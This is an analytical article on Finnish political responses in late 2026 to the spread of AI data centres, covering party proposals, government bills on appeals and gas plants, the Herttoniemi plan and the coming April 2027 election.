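Minja Koskela, the leader of the Left Alliance, called for a national strategy on data centres on 13 October. Her statement came out the morning after about 100 people protested outside Google's Helsinki office, but Demokraatti's *Vasemmistoliiton Koskela* (2026) does not present it as a response to the protest. Koskela says Finland does not need data centres that do not benefit Finns. She wants the country to be more selective about which projects it approves and to ban cryptocurrency-mining centres.

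The ban on cryptocurrency mining would not affect AI data centres, including those of Google and Microsoft. It would free some electricity for other uses, but less than it seems in the hours when electricity is scarcest, because many miners already switch off when the price is high. Miners usually earn little per megawatt-hour, so they have much more reason to switch off than AI centres do.

The Left Alliance's other proposals would cost the large companies more. The party wants a separate tax on data centres and four obligations for their operators:

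- to sign long-term contracts for renewable electricity
- to provide balancing power, which can cover sudden shortages
- to compensate for environmental damage
- to use their waste heat

The obligation to use waste heat would affect where companies build. A centre in Helsinki could heat many homes. At Hamina, the heat that Google recovers can cover about 80% of the local network's annual demand, but this is less than 5% of the heat the site gives off. A strict rule might be impossible to meet at Muhos or Otanmäki.

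Koskela also says that by some estimates at most 30% of Google's latest investment will go to Finnish production. That would be at most 3.9 billion euros, while Google expects to add 7.2 billion to Finland's GDP in two years. The two figures measure different things, but Koskela's fits better with the fact that a large share of an AI data centre's budget goes on foreign equipment.

### Google and the municipalities before the marches

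Google addressed its October responses to the authorities and the press. When the agency called for the halt, Sondre Ronander, Google's head of communications for Finland and Norway, told Yle that the company was examining the agency's observations carefully and would follow its instructions. Google apologised a week later, more than three weeks before the marches.

On power, Google had offered much less. Its country manager said in September that its centres would not adjust their electricity use much during price spikes, and there is no sign that the company has changed this position. The wind farms and battery in its plan were part of the original announcement.

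Mikko Kari, the technical director of Muhos, said the municipality had trusted the developer to plan the work properly. That trust was one of the things the marchers objected to, because Muhos stood to gain from the project and also had a duty to check that the work was lawful.

### What followed after 7 November

The day after the marches, 凤凰网 reported that the Finnish government was pushing for legislation to restrain the AI industry's expansion. The report did not name a bill. Two government bills fit the description, but both were under way before the marches. Two other government bills could make things easier for developers.

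| Bill | Ministry responsible | Effect on data centres | Latest known stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign investment permits | Economic Affairs and Employment | A permit for some foreign-owned centres | Draft, out for comment in summer 2026 |
| Neglect of environmental permits | Environment | Stricter rules for companies that skip permits | Before Parliament on 9 October |
| Appeals against zoning plans | Environment | Fewer residents could appeal | Not yet passed on 20 November |
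| Electricity Market Act | Economic Affairs and Employment | Incentives for gas plants beside centres, according to Greenpeace | On its way to Parliament on 3 December |

President Alexander Stubb spoke in favour of growth at Slush, a start-up event in Helsinki, saying that "more is more". Ohisalo (2026), in *Datakeskus, sinun(kin) takapihallesi?*, took this to mean that he thinks the benefits of data centres outweigh the harm. The president has little say in this, because the government and Parliament decide on energy and planning law.

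Maria Ohisalo, a Green member of the European Parliament, published that post on 18 November. She had just visited Loudoun County in Virginia, which has 281 working data centres and 112 more on the way, and noticed how few people were around them. She writes that the Greens want data centre companies to produce their own energy and to adjust their consumption to conditions in the electricity market. Adjusting consumption would help more in a calm winter week, when new wind farms produce very little.

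Ohisalo calls the pace of new projects outrageous, because Finland had 20 on the way in March and 145 by the autumn. The comparison is probably misleading, because the Confederation of Finnish Industries already had 128 projects in its register at the end of June. The March figure may have left out early-stage projects.

Ohisalo also goes further than the security service, Supo, on foreign ownership. Supo warned about authoritarian states, while she says Finland doesn't need American data centres either. Taken literally, that would rule out Google, Microsoft and Meta, and with them most of the largest known projects. But she also says Finland needs international investment, so she may be arguing about who benefits more than proposing a ban.

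### Fewer people who can appeal

On 20 November it emerged that the government wanted to limit residents' right to appeal against zoning plans. Any resident of the municipality can currently appeal to an administrative court. Cedar News' *Jos uusi laki menee läpi, kaikki eivät enää saisi valittaa datakeskuksen kaavasta* (2026), a summary of a report by Yle, explains that mainly the nearest neighbours would keep this right.

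The bill covers all zoning plans. An appeal can delay new housing for a long time even if the court finds nothing wrong with the plan, so the government has a reason for the change unrelated to data centres. The issue is especially pressing in Helsinki, where the city plans and builds a lot.

Still, narrowing the right of appeal would weaken one of the few tools that opponents have. Auvo Anisimaa, who lives six kilometres from Meta's planned site at Ii, might no longer count as a neighbour, even though the project would bring traffic to the road outside. At Muhos, opponents' appeals also brought a building ban into force, which meant that felling trees required a permit. If fewer people could appeal, such bans would probably become rarer and developers could start earlier. The effect depends largely on whether environmental associations would keep their own right of appeal.

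### The surprise in Herttoniemi

A week later, a plan came to light for a data centre worth four billion euros in Herttoniemi, a district in eastern Helsinki. The plan surprised residents and the city's mayors, according to Cedar News' *Datakeskus yllätti Helsingin johdon* (2026), which summarises a report by the tabloid Iltalehti. Multala told Parliament she was astonished and pointed out that the city is responsible for zoning and permits.

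Multala was right about the law, but her answer shows why the marchers want national coordination. Helsinki has far more planners and lawyers than Muhos, yet its leaders didn't know about one of the largest investments in the city. This may be because the existing zoning already allowed a data centre, in which case officials could have handled the project without a political decision.

The four-billion-euro price gives only a rough idea of the size. It would pay for 80 MW at Sesterce's 50 million euros per megawatt, which presumably includes the chips, or roughly 360 MW at about 11 million euros per megawatt, which is closer to the cost of the building alone. Helsinki's district heating network could use much more of the waste heat, which gives Herttoniemi an advantage over Google's northern sites.

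### Gas plants beside data centres

The latest government bill came to public attention on 3 December. Greenpeace says in *Hallituksen esitys kannustaa datakeskuksia rakentamaan fossiilista energiaa* that a change to the Electricity Market Act would encourage companies to build gas-fired power plants next to data centres. It warns that the plants' emissions could reach 30% of what Finland's electricity generation emits today.

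Greenpeace campaigns against fossil fuels, so this is an opponent's description of the bill. Its estimate is still plausible, partly because Finnish electricity is so clean that even a few gas plants would noticeably raise emissions. If Finnish electricity causes about 30 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and a gas plant causes about 400, the 30% corresponds to about 1.9 TWh of gas power a year. Producing that much would take about 220 MW of gas plants running constantly, or about 6,400 MW running only in the 300 hours of the year when electricity supply is tightest. The estimate therefore holds only if gas becomes a regular source of electricity for some centres or companies build a very large number of plants.

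Gas plants could ease the winter shortages and keep prices down for everyone if they ran only in the worst hours. Running them all year would make noise around the clock and undercut one of the main arguments for building data centres in Finland, that its electricity is almost free of fossil fuels. Ohisalo reports that some centres in Virginia already run on fossil energy because the grid there is too full to connect them.

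### Do the responses meet the marchers' demands?

The government has not adopted any of the six demands that Tiedonantaja lists, although some of its bills touch on them. The opposition is closer than the government to the demands on coordination and sanctions.

| Demand | Government | Opposition or citizens' initiative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze on projects | Nothing | Nothing |
| National coordination of permits | Permits for some foreign investors | Left Alliance: national strategy and approval procedure |
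| Limit on the total | Nothing | No figure, but an approval procedure could be used as a limit |
| Heavy sanctions | Bill on neglected environmental permits | Centre Party: fines based on worldwide turnover |
| Secure electricity supply | Possible incentives for gas plants | Greens: flexible use; Left Alliance: balancing power |
| No price rise | Nothing specific | Initiative: conditions for grid connections |

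The foreign investment permit is the closest thing to national coordination in the government's plans, but it would be a poor substitute. It is meant to protect security, so an owner who poses no security risk could presumably get a permit for a centre in an unsuitable place. It also would not cover Finnish developers, whose centres use just as much electricity.

The Left Alliance's approval procedure could do what the marchers want if the law required the authority to consider total electricity use and loss of nature. Without such criteria, it would only add another stage to the process. It could also take the decision away from municipalities such as Pyhäjoki, which has already refused a project on its own.

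The opposition's reluctance to demand a freeze makes political sense. The Centre Party depends on rural voters, who tend to view data centres more favourably than other Finns do, and Kaikkonen's proposal lets it attack Google's conduct without opposing the industry. The Social Democrats have a similar problem, because many construction workers need the jobs. The Left Alliance is freest to be strict, because its supporters were the most in favour of limits.

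### The April 2027 election

The four opposition parties with proposals won 90 of Parliament's 200 seats in 2023, so they can't pass a law before the election without votes from the government's side. Skinnari's bill also has little chance, because Parliament seldom passes an individual MP's bill unless the government supports it.

Parliament also has little time. It usually stops work in early March before an April election, and bills and initiatives it hasn't finished by then lapse, including government bills such as those to limit appeals and encourage gas plants. The investment permit was still a draft in the summer, so it needs to move quickly.

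Submitting the citizens' initiative early could be a disadvantage, because the organisers will have to begin again if the present Parliament receives it but runs out of time. Finnish law gives them six months to submit it after the authorities have checked the signatures, so they may be able to wait for the new Parliament.
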